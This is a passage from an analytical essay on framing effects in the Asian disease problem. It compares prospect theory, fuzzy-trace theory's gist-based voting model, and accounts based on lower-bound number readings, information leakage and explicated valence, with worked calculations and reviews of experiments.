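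People also seem to care about final states when asked about them. Kahneman gives the example of two investors who learn from their brokers that their wealth has changed, one from $4 million to $3 million and the other from $1 million to $1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with her financial situation, but the second is probably happier today. Most readers can see both points, so an attitude to changes need not replace an attitude to states. In the disease problem, a reader could think that fewer deaths are always better but have no settled view about how much risk to take for the chance of saving everyone.

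#### How stable the two functions are

If the functions are part of a lasting attitude, people should give similar answers on different days. The 1992 experiment tested this by repeating six of the gambles in different sessions. The correlation between students' valuations of the same gamble in successive sessions averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean that their relative positions never changed and 0 that one answer didn't help predict the next. So the differences between students were partly stable, but there was also a lot of noise.

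The general pattern was much more consistent. When the chance of the larger outcome was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly avoided risk for gains and mostly sought it for losses. Random answers would almost never produce that agreement. The agreement suggests that the shape of the functions is widespread and fairly robust, at least among graduate students choosing about money, even though a single answer is a poor guide to one person's values.

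But experience may change the functions. Kahneman describes an experiment in which half the participants, chosen at random, received a mug that they could sell to the others. Only about half the expected number of trades took place, apparently because owners saw selling as a loss. In later studies, the economist John List found that experienced sports card traders were much less reluctant to trade, even when trading other goods such as mugs. Kahneman suggests that they had learned to consider an object's long-term value instead of the feeling of getting it or giving it up. If so, loss aversion can weaken with practice, as many attitudes can, and may be partly a habitual way of looking at things.

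### What Tversky and Kahneman thought of it

A person can value gains and losses and still satisfy description invariance. In the bonus problem, the two groups imagined different events. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and could gain more, and the other imagined receiving 2,000 and could lose some of it. A person who cares about gains and losses has a reason to treat these events differently, even though the final amounts are the same. She would violate description invariance only if a new description of the same events changed her choice.

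In the disease problem, every reader can compare the sure option either with doing nothing or with a world without the disease, and the wording only makes one comparison more prominent. A reader's attitude to changes therefore explains her choice only in combination with the comparison she makes.

Tversky and Kahneman did not think prospect theory excused inconsistent choices. In 1979 they wrote that valuing gains and losses must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they expected people to correct their inconsistencies once they noticed them. By 1986 they were less optimistic. When they showed people both versions of the disease problem and discussed the conflict, many still wanted to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, but also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that framing effects are more like visual illusions than arithmetic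 mistakes, because they keep their appeal after people understand them.

These conversations were not a controlled experiment, but they are some evidence against the idea that people's answers reflected no attitude at all. Someone who had picked an answer at random would have little reason to stick to it. Their wish to be consistent is just as important, because it suggests that they thought they were judging one programme and could not settle how good it was, rather than holding separate attitudes to a gain of 200 lives and a loss of 400.

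### How words set the reference point

The theory is weakest in explaining how wording sets the reference point. We can use the formulas to predict what a person will choose from a given reference point, but not which reference point she will have. Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available".

In the original disease problem, "saved" presumably suggests one reference point and "die" another, but the reference point is harder to guess in other cases. DeKay points out that the theory does not specify how people interpret a negation such as "400 people will not be saved", where the verb suggests gains but the phrase describes the people who die. Nor does the theory specify what readers infer about the other 400 people when an option mentions only the 200 who live. This gap matters in experiments that delete or complete parts of the options. Giuliani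 and colleagues add that if one of the programmes is preselected on a form, that programme might become the reference point, and they could not tell from existing theories whether it would override the wording.

A situation can have several possible reference points even when the wording stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler at a racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet that would pay $140. If she measures from her current position, she could gain $140 or lose $10. If she measures from the start of the day, she could break even or finish $150 down, and the bet looks more attractive. Long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, which suggests that many gamblers still measure their results from the start of the day.

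This is a reasonable explanation, but researchers infer the reference point from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If they could choose a reference point after seeing the result, almost any framing effect would fit the theory. The bonus experiments are better evidence, because the researchers decided in advance what would count as a gain or a loss. For the disease problem, the theory needs a similar rule that sets the reference point before participants choose.

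### Reference points based on expectations

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) supplied such a rule in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to happen. Her expectations must be rational, meaning they take account of what she will in fact choose. For example, a person who plans to buy shoes can expect to own them only if she would go through with the purchase once she expected it. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan that passes this test a personal equilibrium.

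Expectations often involve chance, so the reference point can itself be a lottery. In lecture slides on the model, Sarver (2024) gives the example of a person who expects an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. The person feels a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100. If u(c | r) is the value of outcome c when the reference point is r, the value of an option is the average of u(c | r) over every outcome the person might get and every outcome they had expected.

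The rule leaves researchers much less freedom to choose a reference point afterwards, but it makes the disease problem harder to explain. Random assignment gives the two groups the same expectations on average before they read about the programmes, and the programmes have the same outcomes and probabilities in both versions. The reference point, wherever it is, should therefore be the same for both groups.

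Under the 1992 functions, each of three possible reference points leads to the same predicted preference in both groups. Readers might take their reference point from the opening of the story, which tells both groups that the disease will probably kill 600 people. Every programme would then offer gains, and both groups should prefer the sure option, worth 106, to the gamble, worth 94. If readers instead started from their expectations before they heard of the disease, every programme would bring losses, and both groups should prefer the gamble, worth −353, to the sure option, worth −439. Finally, readers who had already planned on the sure option would expect 400 deaths. Sticking to the plan would be worth 0, while the gamble would offer a one-in-three chance of 400 more survivors and a two-in-three chance of 200 fewer, which is worth 0.336 × 194.9 − 0.564 × 238.3, or about −69. Both groups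 should stay with the sure option, here mainly because of loss aversion.

In all of these cases, the choice depends on the reference point but never on whether the programme's description mentions survivors or deaths. The model sometimes allows several plans that a person would carry out. Sarver's slides add a step in which the person chooses the best of these plans, and this choice also depends on the outcomes, not the wording.

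A follow-up article, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, reports that the model matches the predictions of the original prospect theory when a risk is a surprise, but predicts that people will avoid a risk they anticipated. The disease certainly surprises experimental participants, but it surprises both groups equally, so surprise cannot explain why they choose differently.

Wording could still move the reference point if it changed what people expected, as it might for readers who take "200" to mean "at least 200". But those readers would be responding to different information, not to wording alone.

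Expectations may well be the right reference point for wages, purchases and other outcomes that people have had time to anticipate. To explain the disease problem, however, prospect theory needs a reference point that can move while expectations stay the same. Kahneman later attributed framing effects to "the passive acceptance of the formulation given". On this account, readers respond to whatever the description brings to mind most easily, so the certainty of saving people seems especially attractive and the certainty of letting people die seems especially hard to accept. This seems closer to what readers do than a change in their expectations, but it explains the effect more by how they represent the options and less by the value function.

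## The view that people apply stable values to the gist of the options

Prospect theory leaves open how readers represent the two programmes in the disease problem. Fuzzy-trace theory addresses this question. The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed it from research on memory and children's reasoning, and they propose that people apply lasting values to the gist of each option.

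Reyna's theory borrows prospect theory's idea that people edit options before evaluating them. In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna (2012) accepts that prospect theory seems to describe what people do when they process numbers, but she thinks they usually decide on cruder grounds, such as whether anyone will be saved at all.

### Gist and verbatim representations

Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" forms a verbatim representation of the exact words and number. She also forms gist representations, such as "some people will be saved". Reyna holds that people work from these representations even when the text is still in front of them.

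Psycholinguists had already distinguished the wording of a sentence from its meaning, but they generally assumed that people store the words, extract the meaning and then forget the words. In fuzzy-trace theory, people represent the wording and the meaning at roughly the same time, and they store, retrieve and forget the two separately. Someone can therefore have a gist and still remember the numbers. A reader of the disease problem could know that 200 of the 600 people will live, and even work out that both programmes save 200 on average, but still base her choice on the gist that some people will live. She could then show a framing effect without having misunderstood the facts.

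People can represent the same quantity at several levels of precision. The simplest is categorical gist, which distinguishes only some from none. Ordinal gist also distinguishes less from more. At the interval level, people use the actual amounts and can combine them with probabilities to estimate each option's expected value, or average outcome. Adults tend to rely on the simplest level that distinguishes the options, and Reyna says this tendency grows with age and experience.

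*Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (Broniatowski and Reyna, 2015) gives the example of two medical treatments, one with a 20% chance of death and the other with 10%. Both carry some risk, so their categorical gist is the same, and a patient has to compare a higher risk with a lower one. If one of the treatments carried no risk, she could choose using only the difference between some risk and none.

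What counts as a lot or a little depends on the subject. A 20% chance of rain is low, but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. People may treat a small enough amount as none.

### One value and two contrasts

A simple representation doesn't favour either programme by itself. Reyna points out that someone who saw the choice in terms of some and none, but did not value human life, would not necessarily prefer either option. To reach a preference, people must retrieve a value from long-term memory and apply it to the gist. In the disease problem, they apply the value that saving some people is better than saving none. A choice between bets would require a different value, such as that some money is better than no money.

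In the survival version, saving 200 people and saving 600 both count as saving "some". At this level of detail, the sure option saves some people, while the gamble saves either some or none. A reader who values lives therefore has good reason to choose the sure option.

In the death version, 400 deaths and 600 deaths both count as "some people die". The gamble's worst result is therefore the same as the sure option's, and its best is that nobody dies, so the same reader has good reason to gamble.

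In both versions, the reader wants people to live and picks the option that looks better by that standard. Unlike prospect theory, this explanation does not require her to like or dislike risk.

"Saving some is better than saving none" and "nobody dying is better than some dying" are different comparisons. But both follow from the view that it's better for more people to live, so the theory can explain both choices with one lasting attitude.

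Both gists of the sure option are also true, since some people will live and some will die. A reader who kept both facts in mind would compare "some live and some die" with "everyone lives or everyone dies", and her concern for lives would give her a reason to choose each option. On this account, the framing effect occurs because each wording leads her to represent only part of the outcome.

Fuzzy-trace theory therefore only partly conflicts with the argument that people who respond to framing have no attitude. According to the theory, the reader has a stable attitude to human life but no stable ranking of the two programmes. She still forms that ranking while she answers, much as Slovic thought. The disagreement is about what she forms it from, which the theory specifies more precisely than the general claim that people construct their preferences.

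The evidence for stored values is less direct than the evidence for gist. Few people doubt that most people prefer saving lives to losing them, so researchers have concentrated on how people represent the options. A more demanding test would use outcomes that participants don't care about. If the theory is right, the difference between "some" and "none" should then have little effect on their choices, however positive or negative the wording.

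### The voting model

Reyna and the engineer David Broniatowski turned the theory into a formula. For each level of representation, the model includes a "vote" of −1 if that level favours the sure option, +1 if it favours the gamble and 0 if it favours neither. Broniatowski and Reyna (2016), in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, give the probability that a person gambles as

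P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + b)).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the categorical, ordinal and interval votes, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are their weights. The term b represents a general tendency to take risks, and a positive b raises the chance of gambling. If the weighted votes sum to zero and b is zero, the probability of gambling is 50%.

One of their examples is a choice between $180 for certain and a 0.9 chance of $250, with nothing otherwise.

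- At the categorical level, the choice is between some money and either some money or none. This favours the sure option, so the vote is −1.
- At the ordinal level, the sure option offers less money with more certainty, and the gamble offers more money with less certainty. Neither is better in both respects, so the vote is 0.
- At the interval level, the sure option is worth $180 and the gamble is worth 0.9 × $250 = $225 on average. This favours the gamble, so the vote is +1.

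If each vote has a weight of 1, the total is zero. Broniatowski and Reyna then suppose that b is 0.25, a slight preference for risk, so the chance of gambling is 1/(1 + e^−0.25), or 56%.

That result doesn't quite fit the theory. If adults mainly rely on the simplest gist that separates the options, most of them should take the $180, because the difference between some money and none is enough to decide. Equal weights leave out this tendency. If the categorical vote had a weight of 2 and the interval vote a weight of 1, the chance of gambling would fall to 32%. Broniatowski and Reyna describe equal weights as a simplifying assumption, but it affects the prediction whenever the levels conflict.

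The levels do not conflict in the disease problem. In the survival version, the categorical vote is −1. The ordinal vote is 0, because the sure option saves fewer people but with more certainty. The interval vote is also 0, because both programmes save 200 people on average. In the death version, the categorical vote becomes +1 and the others stay at 0.

Broniatowski and Reyna (2015) report an average weight of 0.6 for standard framing problems in several studies. With that weight and no risk term, the chance of gambling is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35%, in the survival version and 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 65%, in the death version.

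| Choice | Categorical vote | Ordinal vote | Interval vote | Weight | b | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 or a 0.9 chance of $250 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Disease problem, survival version | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 35% |
| Disease problem, death version | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 65% |

The gap between the versions is 29 percentage points, close to the 22 and 26 points in the larger bodies of research and well below the 50 points in 1981. A weight of about 1.1 and a risk term of about 0.16 would reproduce the 1981 results exactly. But that fit would be weak evidence for the model, because a single experiment produces only two percentages and the model has two numbers to adjust. The model has to be judged across many problems, where the votes change and the weights can't change freely with them.

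The risk term seems to represent something separate from framing. In DeKay's experiment, which used four scenarios, participants chose the gamble in 24% of choices in the standard gain problems and 48% in the standard loss problems. Those figures correspond to a weight of about 0.53, near the earlier average, and a risk term of about −0.63. His participants responded to the wording about as much as usual, but they were more cautious overall. Broniatowski and Reyna compared the risk term across 26 studies of the disease problem from different countries. It tended to be lower in countries that score higher on an index of discomfort with uncertainty, with a correlation of −0.455. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is only modest support.

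#### When one programme saves more people

In Reyna's variant of the survival version, the gamble offers a one-in-three chance of saving 630 people, or 210 on average. The interval vote is now +1. With a weight of 0.6, it cancels the categorical vote, and the chance of gambling is 50%. If the gamble had a similar advantage in the death version, both votes would favour it, and the chance of gambling would be 77%.

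The gap is still 27 points, so the model is consistent with the earlier finding that framing effects persist when the averages are unequal. However, the interval vote would be the same whether the gamble saved one extra person or a hundred, which is hard to believe. Reyna herself says that expected value affects how strongly people prefer an option, by an amount that depends partly on their skill with numbers.

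People's weights also vary with the design of the experiment. When the same people answer both versions, the average weight falls to 0.47, which implies a gap of 23 points. Broniatowski and Reyna attribute this to participants who enjoy thinking hard, notice that the two problems are related and make their answers consistent. These people may have had the same values and gists as everyone else but corrected their answers.

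### Evidence from memory

The formula would describe choices equally well if the categorical vote were only a label for the effect of wording. Reyna and Brainerd rely on memory experiments to show that people have separate gist representations.

Suppose a child hears "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". An experimenter later asks whether she heard "The bird is under the table". She didn't, but it follows from what she heard, so she may say yes if she remembers the gist. If people extract the gist from their memory of the exact words, children who recognise the original sentences should be more likely to make this mistake.

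Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested children's memory for sentences both immediately and a week after they heard them. When asked to accept only the exact sentences they had heard, children who recognised the originals were neither more nor less likely to mistakenly accept true inferences from them. When asked to go by meaning instead, those who recognised the originals were more likely to accept the inferences.

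Reyna describes how the relationship between recognizing the original sentences and recognizing the inferences can also change with the strength of people's memories. After a week it became positive, apparently because the exact words had faded and people used gist to judge both. When researchers strengthened memory for the words by repeating the sentences and testing sooner, the relationship became negative, because people who remembered the exact sentences could tell that they had not heard the inference. It would be difficult to explain all of these results if people had only one kind of memory for a sentence, and Reyna says the researchers designed the experiments to test these predictions.

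People can also pick up a meaning without being able to identify the word that conveyed it. They process the word "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", even when "doctor" appears too briefly for them to recognise it later. By contrast, people can remember nonsense syllables exactly for a short time, even though the syllables have little meaning.

More recent research supports the same distinction. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, analysed 26 articles containing 176 experimental conditions in which people study a list and then classify test items as old, similar or new. Someone who studied "sofa" might call "couch" similar because she remembers seeing "sofa", or old because the meaning seems familiar. A statistical model uses the pattern of answers to estimate how often people retrieve each kind of memory.

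In earlier experiments that Liu and Brainerd describe, repeating the words increased one of the estimates of verbatim memory but did not change the estimates of gist memory. Including more words from the same category increased the estimates of gist memory. They conclude that the method separates the two kinds of memory reliably, although the test format makes it harder for people to use exact memories to reject similar words.

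These experiments make it credible that people store gist separately, but they don't show that people choose by gist when they can see all the numbers. Studies of reasoning come closer to showing this. *Explaining "Memory Free" Reasoning* reports that children's logical and mathematical inferences did not depend on their memory for the information they reasoned from, which is surprising because accurate reasoning would seem to require accurate memory. According to Reyna (2004), findings like these prompted fuzzy-trace theory. In some problems where the numbers suggested the wrong answer, removing them improved people's reasoning. Choosing may work the same way, but the best test is to remove the numbers from the choice problems.

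### Framing without numbers

Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, replaced numbers with vague words. In one condition they removed the numbers of people, so the survival version offered a choice between saving some people and a one-in-three chance of saving many, with a two-in-three chance of saving none. In another they kept the numbers of people but removed the probabilities, so the gamble had "some probability" of saving 600 and a higher probability of saving none. In a third they removed both.

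People showed a framing effect in every condition. According to Reyna's later account, the effect was largest when all the numbers were gone. She argues that this is hard to explain if framing effects come from how people perceive numbers.

People often avoid options with unclear probabilities, so vagueness might have influenced the results. Reyna replies that people sometimes preferred the vaguer option, and that their preferences remained strong when both options were vague.

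The largest effect has a simpler explanation, however, which is that removing all the numbers makes the two programmes unequal. The survival version then offers a choice between saving some people and a gamble that might save some people or none. If "some" means the same number throughout, the sure option saves more people on average. In the death version, fewer people die on average under the gamble, for the same reason. Someone who calculated expected value or followed prospect theory would therefore switch between the options just as someone who relied on gist would.

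The condition with "some" and "many" is better evidence, because readers can still see from the wording that the gamble could save more people than the sure option. The effect persisted there, so it does not require exact numbers of people. A defender of prospect theory could still say that readers imagined rough quantities and valued them along the usual curve. Reyna and Brainerd also deleted parts of the gambles while keeping the remaining numbers, which is a harder test for prospect theory.

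Reyna and Brainerd also addressed the idea that people merely choose whatever sounds good. In some problems, they described one option positively and the other negatively. People following the tone of the words should have chosen the positive option, but participants did not. The researchers concluded that people converted both options into positive terms before comparing them.

This result counts against the simplest version of the view that people have no attitude and take their answer from the wording. But it is also a problem for fuzzy-trace theory, because if people always converted deaths into survivors, they would represent both versions of the disease problem the same way and there would be no framing effect. The theory needs an account of when people convert a description and when they accept it as written.

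### Whether the theory chooses gists after the fact

That difficulty is part of a broader objection. A critic could say that researchers are free to choose whichever gist fits the answers people gave. Since 200 is only a third of 600, a reader of the survival version might reduce the sure option to "most people will die" and so prefer to gamble. If researchers could attribute "some are saved" to those who chose the sure option and "most will die" to those who gambled, the theory could explain any choice after the fact without predicting it.

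Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, replies that gist is "not some post hoc speculation", because people make the simplest meaningful distinction that separates the options. For a quantity, that is some versus none. The theory predicts that people use more precise categories, such as most and few, only if some and none do not separate the options. In the disease problem they do, which rules out the critic's alternative before anyone answers. Broniatowski and Reyna (2014), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, add that knowledge of the subject limits which gists people can use in a given context.

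Reyna applies the same rule to a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. People also choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many prefer the chance of $5 million. The second pair differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of $1 million in each option has become an 89% chance of nothing. According to expected utility theory, a change common to both options should not affect the choice.

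When one option is $1 million for certain, the categorical choice is between some money and either some money or none, which favours the certain option. In the other pair, both options could pay some money or none, so people need a finer distinction. Reyna says that they compare less money with more and choose the chance of $5 million. She needs no new kind of gist to explain the result, which is a good sign for the theory.

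The explanation doesn't quite match the voting model. In the model, the ordinal level favours an option only if it is at least as good in every respect. The chance of $5 million (10%) is slightly smaller than the chance of $1 million (11%), so the ordinal vote should be 0 unless people treat the two chances as equal. The interval vote would still favour the larger prize, which is worth $500,000 on average compared with $110,000. Both versions of the theory therefore predict the same choice for different reasons, and a critic could fairly ask which version describes what people do.

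In *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory*, Broniatowski and Reyna (2018) tested their model on a large collection of experiments with 16 variations on framing effects and the Allais problem. It predicted the results of 82 of 88 pairs of gain and loss conditions, or 93%. When they examined the studies individually, it predicted 153 of 170, or 90%. This is strong evidence that a small set of rules can account for a wide range of results. But Reyna has criticised other researchers for equating the explanation of known results with prediction, and many of these results were known before she and Broniatowski built the model. The experiments she and Brainerd designed in 1991 to test the theory are more persuasive evidence that it can predict new results, though there were far fewer of them.

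The theory's rules are least clear for negative descriptions. Suppose the sure option in the survival version is that "400 people will not be saved", and the gamble mentions only a two-in-three chance that "no people will be saved". The gists are "some will not be saved" and "none will be saved", and the theory needs a rule for which is worse. DeKay found that the 2018 model did not state one, and that its other assumptions oddly imply that saving nobody is preferable to not saving some people. He therefore tested three versions of the theory: one that followed this implication, one that treated the two gists as equally good or impossible to compare, and one that treated saving nobody as worse.

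The version that made saving nobody worse fitted people's choices best. It is also the most sensible version, so there is a reason to choose it besides rescuing the theory, but the original rules did not lead to it on their own. In all three versions, differences in gist strongly predicted what people chose. Yet when the options were described as losses, people gambled more often than their supposed gists could explain, so either they represented the options somewhat differently or something else in the wording also influenced them.

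## The view that the two descriptions say different things

The wording may also give readers information. Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory both assume that readers take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to report the same facts. If readers learn different things from the two sentences, someone with a stable attitude to human life could have good reason to change her choice.

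### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The usual argument for equivalence is that if exactly 600 people are at risk and a programme saves exactly 200 of them, exactly 400 die. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this "proof by arithmetic" and objects that it assumes people read the numbers as exact. Linguists agree that a number can mean an exact amount, a minimum, a maximum or an approximation, depending on the context. If a museum says that visitors need £10 to get in, for example, people understand this as at least £10. Even five-year-olds understand some numbers this way.

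The introduction to the disease problem tells readers to assume that the scientific estimates are "exact". But when Mandel asked people what the number in the sure option meant, 58% of those who read the survival version and 54% of those who read the death version said "at least".

The gamble leaves less room for interpretation than the sure option, because its probabilities add up to one and each of its outcomes accounts for all 600 people. The sure option accounts for only 200 people in one version and 400 in the other. A reader who treats those numbers as minimums must guess what happens to everyone else.

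Suppose she suspects that 5% of the people the sure option leaves out will share the fate of those it mentions. In the survival version, she expects 20 of the other 400 people to live, which makes 220 survivors. In the death version, she expects 10 of the other 200 to die, which leaves 190. The gamble still saves 200 on average, so the sure option is better than the gamble in the survival version and worse in the death version. A higher percentage would make the difference larger.

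| Share of unmentioned people expected to meet the same fate | Survivors under the sure option, survival version | Survivors under the sure option, death version | Average survivors under the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 220 | 190 | 200 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 200 |

This reader switches because she wants as many people as possible to live, which explains her choices without a reference point, a curved value function or a gist. Someone who didn't care about the victims would have no such reason to switch. If most people read the problem her way, the argument from framing effects to missing attitudes fails because its second premise, that the descriptions are equivalent, is false.

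### How people say they read the numbers

Mandel tested this explanation in experiments published in 2014. In one, participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, then said whether they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at least", "exactly" or "at most". Of the participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most".

Only the people who answered "at least" showed the usual framing effect. Those who answered "exactly" showed none, and Mandel and Kapler add that the few who answered "at most" showed the reverse, as expected, since saving at most 200 people is worse than letting at most 400 die. Mandel found that 76% of people had chosen the option that was better under their own reading of the two.

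Other participants read a sure option that accounted for everyone, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The share who answered "at least" fell to 24%, and 59% answered "exactly". When both options were complete, the wording had no effect on people's choices.

These results fit the explanation well, but participants reported their reading only after choosing. Someone who had picked the sure option because it sounded good might have answered "at least" to justify her choice. The experiment also had only 147 participants. Even if all had seen the incomplete descriptions, only about 44 would have answered "exactly", or 22 for each version. With groups of that size, a framing effect of the usual 22 to 26 points would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

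Mandel also describes a version of the disease problem that explains the numbers by saying that only 200 doses of vaccine are available. With this explanation, 71% of people who read the survival version took "200" to mean "at most 200", and 64% of those who read the death version took "400" to mean "at least 400". These readings are equivalent, because if at most 200 of 600 people live, at least 400 die. An earlier experiment by Jou and colleagues found no framing effect when people knew about the vaccine, as Mandel's account predicts. However, the shortage also makes it obvious that the other 400 people will die, so it may have removed the effect by reminding readers of them rather than by changing how they read "200".

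### Adding the word "exactly"

A more direct test puts the missing word into the problem. In another of the 2014 experiments, Mandel gave some participants the original disease problem and others a problem in which the sure option would save "exactly 200 people" or let "exactly 400" die. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the survival version and 26% in the death version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap was 16 points instead of 32. A third group read "at least" instead of "exactly", and their gap was larger than the one with the original wording.

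The reduction from 32 points to 16 was not statistically significant. With only about 38 people in each group, the 16-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true gap could have been zero or as large as it was with the original wording.

Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson therefore repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group. In *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, they reported a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. They found the same when they asked how strongly people preferred their chosen option, the measure that Mandel had emphasised. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in a classroom demonstration for years. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die, a gap of 38 points.

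Mandel welcomed the replication and answered it in *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference*. The larger samples make it hard to believe that lower-bound readings cause most of the framing effect. His account could be defended by arguing that "exactly 200 people will be saved" limits only the number the programme saves, and that a few others might recover without it. But the story says that the disease is expected to kill all 600, and it seems unlikely that many readers counted on unaided recoveries.

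### Training people to read the numbers as exact

A single word may not be enough to change how people read a description. In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin, who favour fuzzy-trace theory, went further by using instructions and worked examples to teach participants that the stated numbers were exact and how to work out what a description had left out. They tested participants' understanding before and after the framing problems and excluded anyone who still read the numbers differently. The remaining participants still showed a framing effect.

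This is better evidence than Mandel's questionnaire, because the researchers checked how people read the numbers before they chose. It shows that people can understand that 200 survivors means 400 deaths and still respond to the wording.

The best reply is that lower bounds may explain some of the effect but not all of it. Chick and her colleagues accept that ambiguity might account for some of the framing effects in other experiments. DeKay similarly concludes that an ambiguity that differs between the two versions may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

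Philosophers have added that fuzzy-trace theory also relies on a lower bound. The theory counts saving all 600 people as saving "some", so "some" must mean "some and possibly all", not "some but not all". The gist of the sure option is then, in one version, that some and possibly all will live and, in the other, that some and possibly all will die. A person who chooses by gist is therefore responding to two claims that are not equivalent, even if she could work out that the facts are the same.

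A fuzzy-trace theorist can answer that people hold the exact numbers in mind alongside the gist, and that Chick's participants showed this by passing the test. That seems right, but it makes the two accounts closer than their defenders suggest. On both accounts, the reader's choice depends on a representation that allows more people to live in one version than in the other. The accounts differ over whether she believes that more people might live or merely neglects what she knows.

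### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Chick and her colleagues settled what the numbers meant, but a listener can also learn something from the speaker's decision to use a particular description. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, define a stricter standard, information equivalence. Descriptions meet it only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from which one the speaker chose. When logically equivalent descriptions don't meet this standard, the speaker's choice of description "leaks" information.

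Speakers tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. As Kühberger explains, calling a cup half full suggests that the speaker expected it to be empty. Similarly, "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who knows little about beef can reasonably think better of the package labeled "75% lean". The wording can also hint at what the speaker prefers, which makes it an implicit recommendation.

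Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all programmes do better than expected, and that officials describe 70% of these in terms of lives saved, but only 40% of the others, and the rest in terms of deaths. Out of 200 programmes, they would describe 70 of the better ones and 40 of the others in terms of lives saved. A listener who hears about lives saved can put the chance that the programme is one of the better ones at 70/110, or 64%. If she hears about deaths, the chance is 30/90, or 33%. She learns nothing from the wording only if officials talk about lives saved equally often for both kinds of programme.

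Experimenters normally assign the wording at random, so it carries no information about the programme. But participants don't know this, and they interpret the wording as they would in ordinary conversation, where people usually have a reason for their choice of words.

If listeners are drawing sensible inferences from wording, they should stop when the wording is no longer a reliable guide. Leong (2018) tested this with attribute framing by having speakers and listeners compete instead of cooperate. The speakers no longer chose their wording according to what was normal, and the listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different wordings. A purely automatic reaction to pleasant words would presumably not depend on whether the speaker was an opponent.

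The account also predicts that people who are good at working out what others imply will respond more to framing. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in two experiments with 1,593 participants. If framing effects came from careless reading, we would expect the opposite. However, they did not study gain and loss wording, so their result does not show that the pattern holds in the disease problem.

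Information leakage fits the disease problem less well than it fits ground beef. A shopper may not know how fatty beef usually is, but readers of both versions of the disease problem learn at the start that 600 people are expected to die. They can therefore see that 400 deaths would be better than expected, whichever wording they read. The wording could still hint at a recommendation, for example if "200 people will be saved" sounds like something a supporter of the sure option would say. That is plausible, but readers would have to imagine an adviser who isn't in the story.

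Where leakage does occur, it is a particularly good answer to the argument that framing effects show people have no attitude. A shopper who pays more for "75% lean" has a stable preference for lean beef and is using the label to estimate how good the package is. The philosopher Bermúdez goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational even in people who know the descriptions are equivalent, but the shopper's choice can be defended without that claim.

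### Mentioning only the good or only the bad

According to the explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, readers respond to the valence of what each option explicitly mentions, meaning how good or bad it is. This account requires fewer assumptions than either of these explanations, because readers don't have to misjudge the number of survivors or infer anything about a speaker.

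In the survival version, the sure option is described only as a good outcome, that 200 people will be saved. The gamble is described as a mix of good and bad, since it might save everyone or nobody. In the death version, the sure option is described only as a bad outcome, and the gamble is again mixed. If people prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad, they will choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

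The account grew out of an earlier experiment in which Mandel independently varied the verb and the outcome, which the disease problem combines, by using phrases such as "400 people will not be saved". DeKay reports that neither affected people's choices. This suggests that the word "saved" alone is not enough to produce the framing effect.

Kühberger describes another result that fits this view. He and Gradl asked people to evaluate each option separately instead of choosing between them. The wording changed how people evaluated the sure option but had little effect on the gamble, as expected if the gamble is mixed in both versions. Prospect theory predicts that the gamble should also seem much worse when its outcomes are described as deaths, since the change in reference point turns all its gains into losses. The result is also hard to explain with fuzzy-trace theory, because people who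 saw the sure option alone had no "none" to compare it with, unless they supplied it themselves.

Explicated valence is nevertheless very close to categorical gist. Mandel and Kapler note that the two theories make the same predictions for the standard problem. According to categorical gist, readers compare "some saved" with "some saved or none saved". According to explicated valence, they compare "good" with "good or bad", so they don't need to represent quantity, even as some or none.

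This could matter for a modified gamble that offered a one-in-three chance that 580 people will be saved and a two-in-three chance that 590 people will not be saved. The gamble would still save 200 people on average, and its description would still be mixed, so the valence account predicts the usual preference for the sure option. But at least ten people would now survive whatever happened, so readers who thought in terms of survivors would no longer see a contrast between saving some and saving none. The test would be imperfect, because readers might treat ten survivors as practically none or focus on the fact that some people will not be saved.

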